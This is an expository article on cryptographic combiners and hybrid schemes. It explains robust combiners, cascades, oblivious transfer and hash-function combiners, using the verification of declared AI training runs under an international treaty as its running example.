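# Cryptographic combiners and hybrid schemes for treaty verification

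## What a verification protocol asks of cryptography

A cryptographic combiner joins two or more algorithms that do the same job, so that the result is secure as long as enough of them are. For example, someone who doubts one hash function can hash a file with two functions of different design and keep both values. A combiner that joins a classical algorithm with a post-quantum one (an algorithm that runs on ordinary computers but is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers) is called a hybrid scheme. Web browsers already use hybrid schemes to agree on encryption keys.

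Combiners could also help verify international agreements on AI. Such an agreement might cap the size of training runs or require states to declare large ones, and someone would have to check the declarations. The records would pass between governments that distrust each other and perhaps each other's algorithms, and they might be disputed twenty or thirty years later. How much a combiner helps depends on what verification requires of each algorithm, and most of those requirements appear in one simple case.

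### One declared training run

Suppose one state, the prover, trains a large model and makes a declaration about it, and another state, the verifier, wants to know whether the declaration is true. The check has five steps.

1. The prover declares the run: its size, its dates and the data center that hosts it.
2. At intervals during training, the prover saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a log of the data and code used since the last save. Each stretch between two saves is a segment. The prover hashes the records of every segment and commits to them.
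3. The chips that did the work sign the commitments.
4. The prover sends the signed commitments, encrypted, to a data center that both states trust.
5. The verifier picks a few segments at random. The prover opens them by sending the records themselves over the same encrypted link, and staff at the trusted center re-run them to see whether the same weights come out.

The outline follows Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) and takes the chip signatures and the trusted data center from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). It is still a proposal, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of logging as needing more research and development.

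Each step relies on a primitive, a basic cryptographic building block. A **hash function** turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same value, and even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated value. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same value. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than values, so security means only that nobody can find one. A prover who could find one could prepare two versions of a segment before committing, the true version and an innocent one that would pass a re-run. The prover would register the hash value they share, then show the innocent version if the draw selected that segment.

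A prover who writes both versions of a file can find a collision with far fewer attempts than someone forging another party's file would need. The forger must match the hash of a given file, which takes about $2^n$ attempts for an $n$-bit hash function. The prover can use any two inputs with the same hash, and finding such a pair takes only about $2^{n/2}$ attempts. For SHA-256, this means about $2^{128}$ attempts instead of $2^{256}$.

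A long run may have a million segments. To avoid a separate entry for each, the prover arranges the hashes in a **Merkle tree** by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. The root fixes every record below it. To show later that a segment belongs to the tree, the prover hands over the segment and the 20 neighboring hashes along its path to the root, which total 640 bytes with SHA-256. A collision anywhere on such a path would let a cheating prover replace everything beneath it.

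A hash fixes a record but may not conceal it. If a log entry names one of 500 known datasets, the verifier can hash all 500 names and compare. A **commitment** prevents this by hashing the record $m$ together with a long random number $r$. The prover computes $c = H(r \,\|\, m)$ and keeps $r$ secret until the opening. A commitment is binding if the prover cannot change $m$ afterwards, which stops the prover from rewriting the run after the draw. It is hiding if others cannot learn $m$ from $c$, so the verifier cannot read the unopened segments, which are nearly all of them.

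Opening a few segments cannot settle questions about the whole run, such as whether its total computation stayed under a cap. A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces the verifier that a statement about the committed records is true and reveals nothing else about them. A flaw in its soundness would let the prover convince the verifier of a false total. A flaw in its zero-knowledge property could leak the weights to the verifier, and the weights are probably what the prover most wants to keep secret.

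To make a **signature**, the chip uses a private key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. An attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its own identity, state or activity. By forging signatures, the prover could credit declared chips with harmless work they never did, or the verifier could fabricate the record of a forbidden run and accuse the prover of it. Once forgery is known to be possible, a guilty prover can also disown a genuine signature.

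The encrypted link in step 4 begins with a **KEM**, or key encapsulation mechanism, a public-key method for two parties to obtain a shared secret key. The trusted center publishes a public key. The prover uses it to produce a fresh secret key and a ciphertext from which only the center can recover that secret key, then encrypts the records under the secret key with an ordinary cipher such as AES. A cheating prover has little to gain by breaking this step, but the verifier's intelligence service or any third state could tap the line and read records meant only for the trusted center under the agreement.

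The last component is the **random number generator**, which supplies the numbers $r$, the private keys and the random choice of segments to open. If the prover has faked a fraction $f$ of its segments and the verifier opens $m$ of them, the verifier misses all the fakes with probability of about $(1-f)^m$. With 1% faked and 300 opened, that is roughly 5%. If the prover can predict which segments will be opened, it can fake only the others and never be caught. A verifier who can predict the prover's generator can recompute $r$ and the private keys, which defeats the commitments and the encryption without breaking the hash function or the KEM.

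Even a perfectly random choice of segments to check can miss cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "gluing", in which a prover presents pieces of different training runs as one continuous run, so that only the seams between pieces are wrong. If one segment in 10,000 contained a bad seam, opening 300 segments at random would catch it 3% of the time. The paper proposes running a test that takes little compute on every segment.

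### How a treaty differs from a web connection

When a browser connects to a bank, both ends want the connection to be secure against an attacker between them, but in the training-run check each end is a possible attacker on the other. The prover owns the chips and the building, and writes the software that produces the logs. Even the usual definition of a secure signature, under which nobody without the private key can forge one, is not enough here, because it assumes that the key's owner wants to guard it. The chip's owner is the suspect and would like to extract the key. A better algorithm would not prevent that, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a partial remedy in hardware, a separate processor that authenticates the AI chip's data and wipes its secrets when it detects tampering.

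The states must also choose algorithms, and each may suspect that the other knows a weakness in the standard it recommends. Events in December 2026 made this worry concrete. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and its chief technology officer declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

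Outsiders had to guess which algorithms were weak from a list in the National Security Agency's (NSA) public guidance, and two specialists who read it could not settle the question. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large part of the internet, are likely broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and the long RSA keys that Valsorda took as a hint.

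A government that had not been informed would be in their position, with more at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and NIST (2026) said it was still confident in those standards. Both statements may well be true, but a rival state cannot check the first and has little reason to take an American agency's word for the second when, as Soghoian (2026) observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, much of the cryptographic community itself views the NSA as a malicious actor. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI describe have always existed, so this suspicion is reasonable even if nobody planted anything, because one side may know of such flaws before the other.

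All of this gets worse with time, and a treaty record may have to convince an arbitrator decades later, while a web server's signature only has to convince a browser for the length of a connection. Future attacks threaten encryption and hiding from the first day, because an eavesdropper can store ciphertext now and read it after a breakthrough. The NSA warns, in a passage Valsorda quotes, that adversaries are already collecting it. Signatures become vulnerable only when somebody learns to forge them. If that happens in 2045, a signature from 2027 also loses its force, because nobody can tell from the signature alone whether it was made in 2027 or 2045.

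Replacing an algorithm is also slow. Hurst points out that the operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment running for decades, and a signing algorithm built into an AI chip could be just as hard to change. Britain's timetable for moving its highest-priority systems to post-quantum algorithms runs to the end of 2030, and the December discovery did not alter it.

### Assumptions that nobody has proved

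The doubts would matter less if someone could prove the algorithms secure. Anyone who can split a large number into its two prime factors can break RSA. Elliptic-curve systems rest on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, which is to find $k$ given a point $P$ on a curve and the point $Q = kP$ reached by adding $P$ to itself $k$ times. For many schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also give an efficient way to solve such a problem. But as Hurst notes, how hard the problem itself is remains an open question, so the security of these schemes rests on a hardness assumption. The evidence for that assumption is that capable people have long tried and failed to solve the problem efficiently. A proof would be a major result, because it would also show that P differs from NP.

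AI models tested part of that record in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system yet used. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long it takes to find values that make a logical formula true. The refutation has no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm does no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. By the end of that month, according to kjfriedo in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum had posted an algorithm for ordinary computers whose running time on elliptic-curve logarithms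 grows more slowly than exponentially. That growth rate alone does not make a 256-bit curve practical to break. It can take years to discover that an assumption is false, and the discovery may or may not matter at the sizes people use.

Quantum computers threaten both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because breaking either one reduces to finding the period of a repeating function. *Brace for impact* (2025) traces the method for doing that quickly on a quantum computer to Peter Shor. To factor 15, for example, divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders: 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again. The period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives $7^2 = 49$, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the period for a 600-digit number in reasonable time, but a large quantum computer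 could. For an elliptic curve, the function is $f(x,y) = xP + yQ$. Since $Q = kP$, its value stays the same when $x$ grows by $k$ and $y$ drops by 1, so the period reveals $k$. If a treaty backed up RSA signatures with elliptic-curve signatures, a large quantum computer could therefore break both.

No one has built such a machine, but estimates of its size keep falling. *Brace for impact* cites work that puts the requirement for breaking 2048-bit RSA below a million physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), and a later design, Pinnacle, that needs fewer than 100,000. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lowered the RSA estimate to about 23,000 qubits running for 3.14 days, and estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take at most 30,000 qubits running for an hour. These estimates don't form a single trend because they assume different hardware.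 The October estimate assumes a special kind of qubit that never suffers one of the two basic types of error, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that Pinnacle relies on wiring that may be harder to build than a larger, plainer machine.

Hash functions and ciphers such as AES lack the repeating structure, and longer outputs and keys make up for the modest speed-up that quantum search offers against them. In the running example the hashes and hash-based commitments would therefore survive, while the signatures and the KEM would need post-quantum replacements. Those come mainly from three families:

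- **Lattices:** the attacker must solve linear equations spoiled by small random errors. The US standards ML-KEM (for keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) belong here.
- **Codes:** the attacker must correct deliberate errors in a message without knowing the hidden structure of the error-correcting code. Classic McEliece, a KEM, is the best-known case.
- **Hashes:** these signatures need no assumption beyond a sound hash function, though the family offers no KEM.

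The lattice standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks ignore this structure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack that exploits it. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), judged the attack hopelessly impractical in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), because breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The panel also expects the attack to improve. Keyfactor, a security company, reports an August result on Classic McEliece, a code-based scheme. The result makes it possible to distinguish a public key from random noise far faster than before, but has no immediate consequences for the scheme's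 security. The same work includes a heuristic decryption attack.

### Design diversity

Engineers who cannot prove that a part is reliable often use several parts built in different ways, a practice called design diversity. Some airliners carry flight-control computers with different processors and with software written by separate teams, so that one design error does not disable them all. Two identical computers would protect against a burnt-out circuit, but they would share every design error. When a single cause defeats several parts at once, the result is called a common-mode failure. Shor's algorithm would cause one in a system that relied on RSA and elliptic curves, because it would break both.

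A combiner applies design diversity to cryptography. In the running example, the prover could hash each record with two functions, have the chips sign with two algorithms, and mix the keys from two KEMs. CIRG encourages combining schemes with "different mathematical foundations" in this way, and urges standards bodies to approve more varied designs even if they are somewhat less efficient.

Unlike a faulty flight computer, which the others can usually outvote because its output differs from theirs, a broken hash function keeps producing values that look normal. Its users may never learn that somebody can find collisions, so a combiner's security guarantee must hold even when nobody knows which component has failed.

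A combiner also lets each side of a treaty nominate a component. If the records carry both an American SHA-256 hash and a Chinese SM3 hash, each government can rely on its own function to keep the other from swapping a record. However, a function's nationality is a poor guide to its design. SM3 closely resembles SHA-256 internally, so an attack on one might also work on the other. SHA-3, an American standard designed by European cryptographers, differs from SHA-256 far more. How often algorithms with different designs fail independently is a separate question.

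## Robust combiners and what they guarantee

The definition now in general use comes from *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005). A **(k,n)-robust combiner** for a primitive is an efficient algorithm that combines $n$ candidate schemes for that primitive into one that is secure as long as at least $k$ of the candidates are, no matter which. A (1,2)-robust combiner therefore tolerates the failure of either of its two components. A (2,3)-robust combiner also tolerates one failure, but it needs two secure components.

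Taken literally, the definition allows a combiner to ignore its candidates and run some secure scheme of its own. Cryptographers therefore usually require a **black-box** combiner, which may run the candidates but may not depend on how they work inside. Its security proof must be a reduction, a procedure that turns any attack on the combination into attacks on the candidates. The proof for a (1,2) combiner contains two such procedures, one for each candidate. Anyone who broke the combination could then break both candidates, so the combination is secure if either candidate is. For a (k,n) combiner, the reduction has to break at least $n-k+1$ candidates, which leaves fewer than $k$ secure.

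### A proof for split messages

Suppose the prover in the training-run check wants to encrypt records for the trusted data center and has two public-key encryption schemes, $E_1$ and $E_2$, but does not fully trust either. For each message $M$, the prover picks a random string $s_1$ of the same length and computes $s_2 = M \oplus s_1$, where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 in each position where the two strings differ and 0 elsewhere. If $M$ is 1011 and $s_1$ is 0110, then $s_2$ is 1101. The prover sends $E_1(s_1)$ and $E_2(s_2)$, and the center decrypts both shares and XORs them to recover $M$.

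Each share on its own is a uniformly random string, so an eavesdropper who can read only one of them learns nothing about $M$. To prove that the combination is secure, cryptographers use a game in which the attacker, Eve, knows the public keys and chooses two messages of equal length, $M_0$ and $M_1$. She receives an encryption of one of them, selected by a coin flip, and must guess which message was encrypted. A scheme is secure against **chosen-plaintext attack** if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than blind guessing, which wins half the time.

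Now suppose that Eve can beat the combination with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$. An analyst who wants to break $E_1$ alone can use her as follows:

1. The analyst receives the $E_1$ public key that he is supposed to attack. He generates a key pair for $E_2$ himself and gives Eve both public keys.
2. Eve names $M_0$ and $M_1$.
3. The analyst picks a random $s_2$. In his own game against $E_1$, he names the messages $M_0 \oplus s_2$ and $M_1 \oplus s_2$, and receives an encryption of one of them.
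4. He encrypts $s_2$ under $E_2$ and hands Eve the two ciphertexts.
5. Eve answers 0 or 1, and the analyst gives the same answer in his game.

Eve sees exactly what an honest sender would have produced, two random shares whose XOR is $M_0$ or $M_1$. She is therefore right with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$, and so is the analyst. If he swaps the roles of the two schemes, he breaks $E_2$ with the same probability. So $\delta$ must be negligible if at least one scheme is secure. Unusually for a security proof, the reduction loses almost no strength.

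The proof covers an eavesdropper, but Eve can defeat the scheme if she intercepts the ciphertexts $(C_1, C_2)$ and can also send the center other ciphertexts and learn how they decrypt. Dodis and Katz showed in *Chosen-Ciphertext Security of Multiple Encryption* that two submissions are enough. Eve first replaces $C_1$ with an encryption of zero, and the center returns $s_2$. Then she restores $C_1$, replaces $C_2$ the same way, and gets $s_1$. The attack works even if $E_1$ and $E_2$ each resist such **chosen-ciphertext attacks**.

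Their repair binds the two ciphertexts together. For each message, the sender makes a fresh signature key pair, encrypts each share with the verification key as a label, and signs both ciphertexts. Eve cannot sign an altered pair under the old key, and if she uses a new key, the ciphertext she kept no longer decrypts because it carries the old label. Dodis and Katz proved that this version resists chosen-ciphertext attacks even when the attacker holds one of the two decryption keys, provided the component schemes themselves resist such attacks. Calling a combiner robust therefore means little without specifying the kind of attack.

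### Cascades and the importance of being first

Pietrzak (2007), in *Robust Combiners*, traces splitting to a 1981 paper by Asmuth and Blakley, who wanted a cryptosystem harder to break than either of two others. An older method, the **cascade**, encrypts a message with one cipher and then encrypts the result with another, using independent keys.

Even and Goldreich (1984), in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers*, gave a reduction to show that two stages are no worse than one. To attack one cipher, the analyst places it in an artificial cascade, chooses the other cipher's key himself, and runs the cascade-breaking algorithm on the whole. Maurer and Massey (1993), in *Cascade Ciphers*, found that this argument needs an unstated assumption, namely that the attacker cannot exploit knowledge of which plaintexts are likely. Their counterexample uses two tiny ciphers on a four-letter alphabet, each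 with two equally likely keys:

| Input | $C_1$, key 0 | $C_1$, key 1 | $C_2$, key 0 | $C_2$, key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D |
| B | D | D | D | C |
| C | A | B | A | A |
| D | B | A | B | B |

Suppose the sender sends only one letter, A or B. Then $C_2$ is perfectly secure, because it turns either letter into C or D with equal probability. $C_1$ is useless, because it turns A into C and B into D whatever the key. If the sender applies $C_1$ and then $C_2$, A becomes C and then A again, and B becomes D and then B again. The cascade therefore transmits the plaintext, even though $C_2$ alone is perfectly secure.

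The reduction fails because the cascade-breaking algorithm need not work on the plaintexts in the artificial cascade. An analyst attacking $C_2$ wants to recover an A or a B that went into it. In the artificial cascade, those letters come from an initial C or D, which the real sender never sends. The first cipher does not have this problem because its plaintexts are the cascade's plaintexts, and Maurer and Massey proved that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher. Ciphers that XOR the message with a stream of key bits give the same result in any order, so each of them counts as first, and a cascade of such ciphers is at least as strong as the strongest one. Maurer and Massey recommended building a cipher from several small keystream generators with different design principles instead of one large generator.

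The counterexample fails under modern definitions because they don't count $C_2$ as secure. $C_2$ hides A and B but always turns C into A and D into B, so an attacker who may choose any two messages can choose C and D and tell their ciphertexts apart. Herzberg (2002), in *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners*, showed that a cascade is robust against chosen-plaintext attack, in either order. It is also robust if the attacker can have ciphertexts decrypted only before seeing the target, but not if she can continue afterwards. Dodis and Katz describe an attack for the second case, in which the attacker has broken the outer cipher, removes that layer and encrypts the inner ciphertext afresh. This gives her a different ciphertext containing the same message, which the receiver will decrypt for her.

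Herzberg published a shorter version as *On tolerant cryptographic constructions* (2005). He called a construction tolerant if it stays secure as long as a majority, or some other threshold number, of its components are secure. In the same year, Harnik and colleagues asked whether every primitive has a robust combiner.

### Which primitives combine easily

For most of the primitives in the training-run check, the (1,2)-robust combiner takes one line to describe:

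| Primitive | Combiner |
|---|---|
| One-way function (easy to compute, hard to invert) | Apply each function to its own random input and keep both outputs |
| Pseudorandom generator (stretches a short random seed) | XOR the outputs |
| Signature | Sign with both schemes and require both signatures to verify |
| Public-key encryption | Split the message into two random shares |
| Key agreement | Agree on two keys and XOR them |
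| Collision-resistant hash function | Hash with both functions and keep both values |

The table covers the basic security goals only. Real protocols often need more, and that is where hybrid key exchange, for instance, becomes complicated.

These combiners extend easily to more components. If five governments each nominated an encryption scheme, the prover could split every record into five shares, one per scheme, and any four schemes could fail without exposing the record. Harnik and colleagues also gave a general method for more complicated primitives. It combines the candidates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. This is practical only if the two-way combiner does a small, fixed amount of work per candidate, because the work multiplies at every round.

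Commitments are harder to combine because a commitment must protect both its owner and its recipient, and the obvious ways of strengthening either protection weaken the other. A (1,2)-robust combiner does exist for the most common type. It turns each commitment scheme into a one-way function, combines the functions, and builds a new commitment scheme from the result, but the conversions are far too slow for practical use.

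Combining can also fail because a system needs a particular mathematical structure. One such structure is a group, a set whose elements can be added and subtracted, such as the points on an elliptic curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Impossibility of Robust Combiners for Cryptographic Groups* that there is no general way to merge two groups into one that is safe if either is and that can run existing protocols unchanged. Many protocols need more than the hardness of finding $k$ from $P$ and $kP$. They rely on the **decisional Diffie–Hellman** assumption, that someone who sees $aP$ and $bP$ cannot distinguish $abP$ from a random element. If this assumption fails in one group, it also fails for pairs of elements from the two groups, because an attacker can make the distinction in the weak group and ignore the other half of each pair.

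Zhang and colleagues showed that every other generic construction, meaning one that uses only the group operations and no special features of a particular curve, also fails on this point unless all the component groups are secure. The plain discrete logarithm problem does allow combining, but it requires a larger group. To survive the failure of one of two 256-bit groups, a combined group of about 512 bits is enough, while 256 bits are too few. They conclude that designers should generally protect against a broken group in the protocol or in the step that derives the final key. Treaty states therefore could not get this protection by agreeing on one doubly safe curve and leaving the rest of their software unchanged.

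### Oblivious transfer

Harnik and colleagues found the clearest obstacle in **oblivious transfer**, a primitive for joint computation. In the basic form described in *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025), a sender holds two messages and a receiver chooses one to receive. The sender does not learn the receiver's choice, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

Oblivious transfer lets two parties compute on data that neither will show the other. Suppose two states each keep a secret list of suspicious chips and want to know only whether a certain chip is on both lists. The first state sets $a = 1$ if the chip is on its list and $a = 0$ if not, and the second state sets $b$ in the same way. The first state then offers 0 as the first message and $a$ as the second. The second state takes the first message if $b = 0$ and the second if $b = 1$, so it receives 1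 only if the chip is on both lists. If the chip is not on its own list, it receives 0 and learns nothing about $a$. The first state learns nothing about $b$ until the second announces the result. Larger computations consist of many such steps, and oblivious transfer is enough to compute any function of two parties' secrets, even if one party cheats.

Two trivial protocols for oblivious transfer each protect only one party. In one, the sender sends both messages, which hides the receiver's choice but reveals the message the receiver did not choose. In the other, the receiver announces the choice and the sender sends only that message, so the sender learns the choice. A combiner that turned these two into a secure protocol would achieve oblivious transfer without any assumptions, which is impossible.

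This is not yet a proof, because a (1,2) combiner does not have to work when both candidates are bad. Harnik and colleagues completed it by considering two worlds. In World 1, candidate $A$ is broken and candidate $B$ is secure, and in World 2 the reverse is true. A (1,2) combiner must work in both, since each has one secure candidate. They then removed both candidates and had the parties simulate them. The sender simulates $A$ and sees everything that either party feeds into it, and the receiver does the same for $B$. Since no real oblivious transfer is left, one party must be able to cheat.

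If the sender can cheat, she uses what she saw while playing $A$. In World 1 she can see the same things by breaking $A$, so she can cheat there too, even though $B$ is secure. If the receiver can cheat, the same argument applies to $B$ in World 2. Either way, the combiner fails in a world where it should have worked.

The argument works only if the sender in World 1 sees every message that candidate $A$ produces, so the theorem covers only **transparent** black-box combiners, in which any message a party generates with a candidate goes to the other party. Most known combiners are transparent, but the slow combiner for commitments is not, because it runs the candidates offline. Harnik and colleagues left open whether a combiner of that sort exists for oblivious transfer.

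Designers can also get around the theorem by choosing candidates with stronger guarantees. Some oblivious transfer protocols, built on factoring or discrete logarithms, protect the receiver unconditionally, so only the sender's protection depends on an unproven assumption. Two such protocols are simple to combine. Recent work on **oblivious pseudorandom functions** follows the same pattern. In these protocols, a server holds a secret key, and a client learns the value of a keyed function on an input that the server never sees. *Combining Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions* (Faller, Fischlin and colleagues, 2025) proves that no combiner can work without some assumption about how a component may fail. It then gives efficient combiners for components with certain statistical guarantees, which the most widely used classical protocol and the most efficient post-quantum candidates all have.

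With three candidates, of which two are secure, a combiner for oblivious transfer does exist. Harnik and colleagues built it from two simpler pieces:

- **Protecting the receiver.** The parties run two candidates, and the receiver splits the choice $c$ into random bits with $c_0 \oplus c_1 = c$, one for each run. To make the answers fit, the sender picks a random bit $r$ and offers $r$ and $r \oplus m_0 \oplus m_1$ in one run, then $r \oplus m_0$ and $r \oplus m_1$ in the other, where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the sender's two one-bit messages. The XOR of the two bits received is always $m_c$. The choice stays hidden if either candidate is secure, but the sender is safe only if both are.
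- **Protecting the sender.** The sender splits each message into three random shares, and the parties run three protocols with the same choice. The receiver would have to cheat in all three to learn both messages. A single leaky protocol is enough to expose the receiver's choice.

The full combiner applies the receiver's protection to the pairs $AB$, $AC$ and $BC$, then feeds the three results into the sender's protection. If only $C$ is broken, every pair still contains a secure candidate, so the receiver's choice stays hidden in all three. The pair $AB$ is secure for both parties, which is enough to protect the sender. The construction makes only six calls to the candidates. *OT-Combiners via Secure Computation* (Harnik, Ishai and colleagues) later gave a general method for $n$ candidates with a limited number of faulty ones.

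For signatures, two rival states can each nominate one scheme and rely on their own. For a joint computation on secret data, they would generally need a third candidate that both consider sound, because each state has to assume that its rival's candidate is broken.

### Surviving a failure and gaining strength

Robustness is easy to confuse with two stronger claims. One is that a combination is harder to break than its best component. Triple DES was meant to achieve this by applying an aging cipher with a 56-bit key three times. Double encryption would have gained little, because an attacker with one known message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under all $2^{56}$ possible first keys, decrypt the ciphertext under all $2^{56}$ possible second keys, and look for a match. This takes about $2^{57}$ operations, not the $2^{112}$ suggested by the combined key length of 112 bits. A few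 more known messages eliminate the false matches. Maurer and Massey thought it reasonable to conjecture that cascades of keystream ciphers are usually much stronger than their strongest component, but they could prove only that the cascade is at least as strong. Combining hash functions can also add less security than expected.

The other claim, which cryptographers call **amplification**, is that several weak components make a strong whole. Suppose an attacker can tell each component from an ideal one with a small but real advantage. If the flaws behave like independent random events, an attacker should need all of them to occur at once, but they may not behave that way. For example, if random number generators are perfect except that the first bit of every output is 0, the first bit of their XOR is also 0, however many are combined. XOR is still a robust combiner, since adding one perfect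 generator would fix the output, but it does not amplify the security of these flawed generators.

*Security Amplification via Robust Indistinguishability Combiners* (Applebaum, Bitansky and Geier, 2026) shows when a combiner amplifies security. It considers $n$ components, each at a statistical distance of at most $\delta$ from an ideal one, and a combiner that would be perfectly secure if any one of them were ideal. The paper proves that if $\delta$ is below 0.5, an attacker's advantage against the combination is at most about $(2\delta)^n$. For ten components with $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is about one in ten million. The generators with the stuck bit have $\delta = 0.5$ exactly, so the theorem does not apply to them.

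Practical schemes are close to ideal only against attackers with limited computing power. For these schemes, the theorem also requires the combiner to call each component only once and to remain secure even if the bad components do things that no efficient program could do.

The main application is **functional encryption**, in which a special key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. For example, a verifier might hold a key that reveals the total computation in an encrypted log. Robust combiners for functional encryption already existed, as *Robust Combiners and Universal Constructions for Quantum Cryptography* (2023) notes. Several papers also claimed amplifiers for it, but a gap in their proofs invalidated all of those results. Applebaum and colleagues gave the first amplifier with a valid proof. Given this history, a treaty's designers should not assume amplification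 without a valid proof. They should count on surviving the failures that the combiner tolerates, and not depend on any extra strength.

### Conditions on the components

Even that guarantee requires the components to work correctly, whether or not they are secure. If one of two encryption schemes garbles its share, nobody can recover the message. Harnik and colleagues suggest testing an unfamiliar candidate with $n^2$ random trial runs and rejecting it if any run fails. With $n = 20$, that means 400 runs, and a scheme that fails one time in 20 would pass only about once in 800 million attempts. Random tests are good at catching bugs, but they would almost certainly miss a component that a rival designed to fail only on a particular input.

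For long-lived archives, a better safeguard is to keep the message recoverable even if one component is lost. Dodis and Katz's construction also works with threshold sharing, in which any two of three shares recover the message and a single share reveals nothing. The record then stays readable if one scheme becomes unusable, and stays secret if one is broken. However, an attacker who breaks two schemes can now read it, whereas with an ordinary three-way split they would have to break all three.

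The keys must also be independent. Maurer and Massey point out that if someone encrypts twice with the same keystream cipher and the same key, the second XOR cancels the first and restores the plaintext. The reduction for split messages also requires independence, because the analyst generates the second key without knowing anything about the first. Deriving both keys from one short password would break that step.

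Finally, a bad component must not have access to the other components' data. The proof assumes that a broken $E_1$ can reveal $s_1$ but cannot access $s_2$. Splitting is safer than a cascade in this respect because it gives each scheme only a random string, while the first cipher in a cascade handles the whole message. If a hostile state wrote that cipher, the cipher could encode parts of the message in the length of its output, which the second layer of encryption usually does not hide. Even with splitting, if both schemes run in the same memory on the same chip, a malicious implementation of one can read the other's share or private key, and the proof no longer applies.

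## Combining hash functions

If the prover in the training-run check hashes each record $M$ with both SHA-256 and SHA3-256 and keeps both values, the record gets a 64-byte combined value:

$$C(M) = \text{SHA-256}(M)\,\|\,\text{SHA3-256}(M)$$

Two different records have the same combined value only if both halves of that value match, so any collision for $C$ is also a collision for SHA-256 and for SHA3-256. This **concatenation combiner** is therefore collision resistant if either function is. This holds however the functions work, even if an adversary designed one of them with full knowledge of the other. But protocols also use hash functions to hide secrets, derive keys and authenticate messages, and concatenation does not suit all of these uses.

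### Secrecy, pseudorandomness and XOR

Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak (2013), in *Robust Multi-Property Combiners for Hash Functions*, show that concatenating the outputs of two hash functions can give a function that is easy to invert, even if one of the two is one-way. In their example, the one-way function uses only the first $n$ bits of its input, and the second function copies those $n$ bits to its output. Anyone can then use the second half of the combined value to find a matching input.

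Concatenation publishes both outputs, so it hides no more than the leakier function does. A function can leak information and still be collision resistant. For example, a function could output the first few bytes of a record, followed by a sound hash of the whole record. A verifier who nominated this function could read those bytes of every record the prover hashed.

The **XOR combiner** outputs $H_1(M) \oplus H_2(M)$, which is only 32 bytes long for two 256-bit functions. It works well for keyed hash functions, which take a secret key along with the message. A keyed function is pseudorandom if someone without the key cannot tell its outputs from random strings. As with pseudorandom generators, the XOR combination is pseudorandom if either function is, provided the keys are independent. Concatenation lacks this property because an observer can examine the weak function's half of the output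 alone.

However, XOR loses the guarantee against collisions. Two records collide under XOR whenever their $H_1$ values differ in exactly the same positions as their $H_2$ values, even if neither function collides on them. Dodis, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Random Oracle Combiners*, point out the extreme case in which $H_2$ is the same as $H_1$, so every record gets the value zero. More subtly, a hostile designer could take a function $G$ for which he knows collisions and propose $H_2(M) = H_1(M) \oplus G(M)$ as a new standard. Its outputs would look as random as those of $H_1$, but the XOR of the two would be $G(M)$. If $G$ copied the first 32 bytes of the record, the XOR would reveal them.

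Fischlin and colleagues built a combiner that keeps the strengths of both constructions. It begins with the two hash values, $L = H_1(M)$ and $R = H_2(M)$, and mixes them in three rounds:

1. Replace the pair $(L, R)$ with $(R,\; L \oplus R)$.
2. Replace the new pair $(L, R)$ with $(R,\; L \oplus f_2(R))$, where $f_2$ is the XOR of the two hash functions, applied to $R$ with the round number in front.
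3. Do the same again with $f_3$.

Every round is reversible, so the mixing creates no new collisions, and a collision in the final output is a collision in both functions. The XOR inside $f_2$ and $f_3$ is pseudorandom if either keyed function is, and it scrambles the half that came from a weak function.

Because the rounds are reversible, anyone can also undo them when there is no key, so they don't hide what a hash function leaks about the record. To protect one-wayness as well, Fischlin and colleagues pass the record through a randomly chosen public permutation before one of the two functions hashes it. The permutation works only for records of a fixed length, and its description is about twice as long as the record. These limits make it impractical for large training logs, and commitments offer more efficient ways to keep a record secret.

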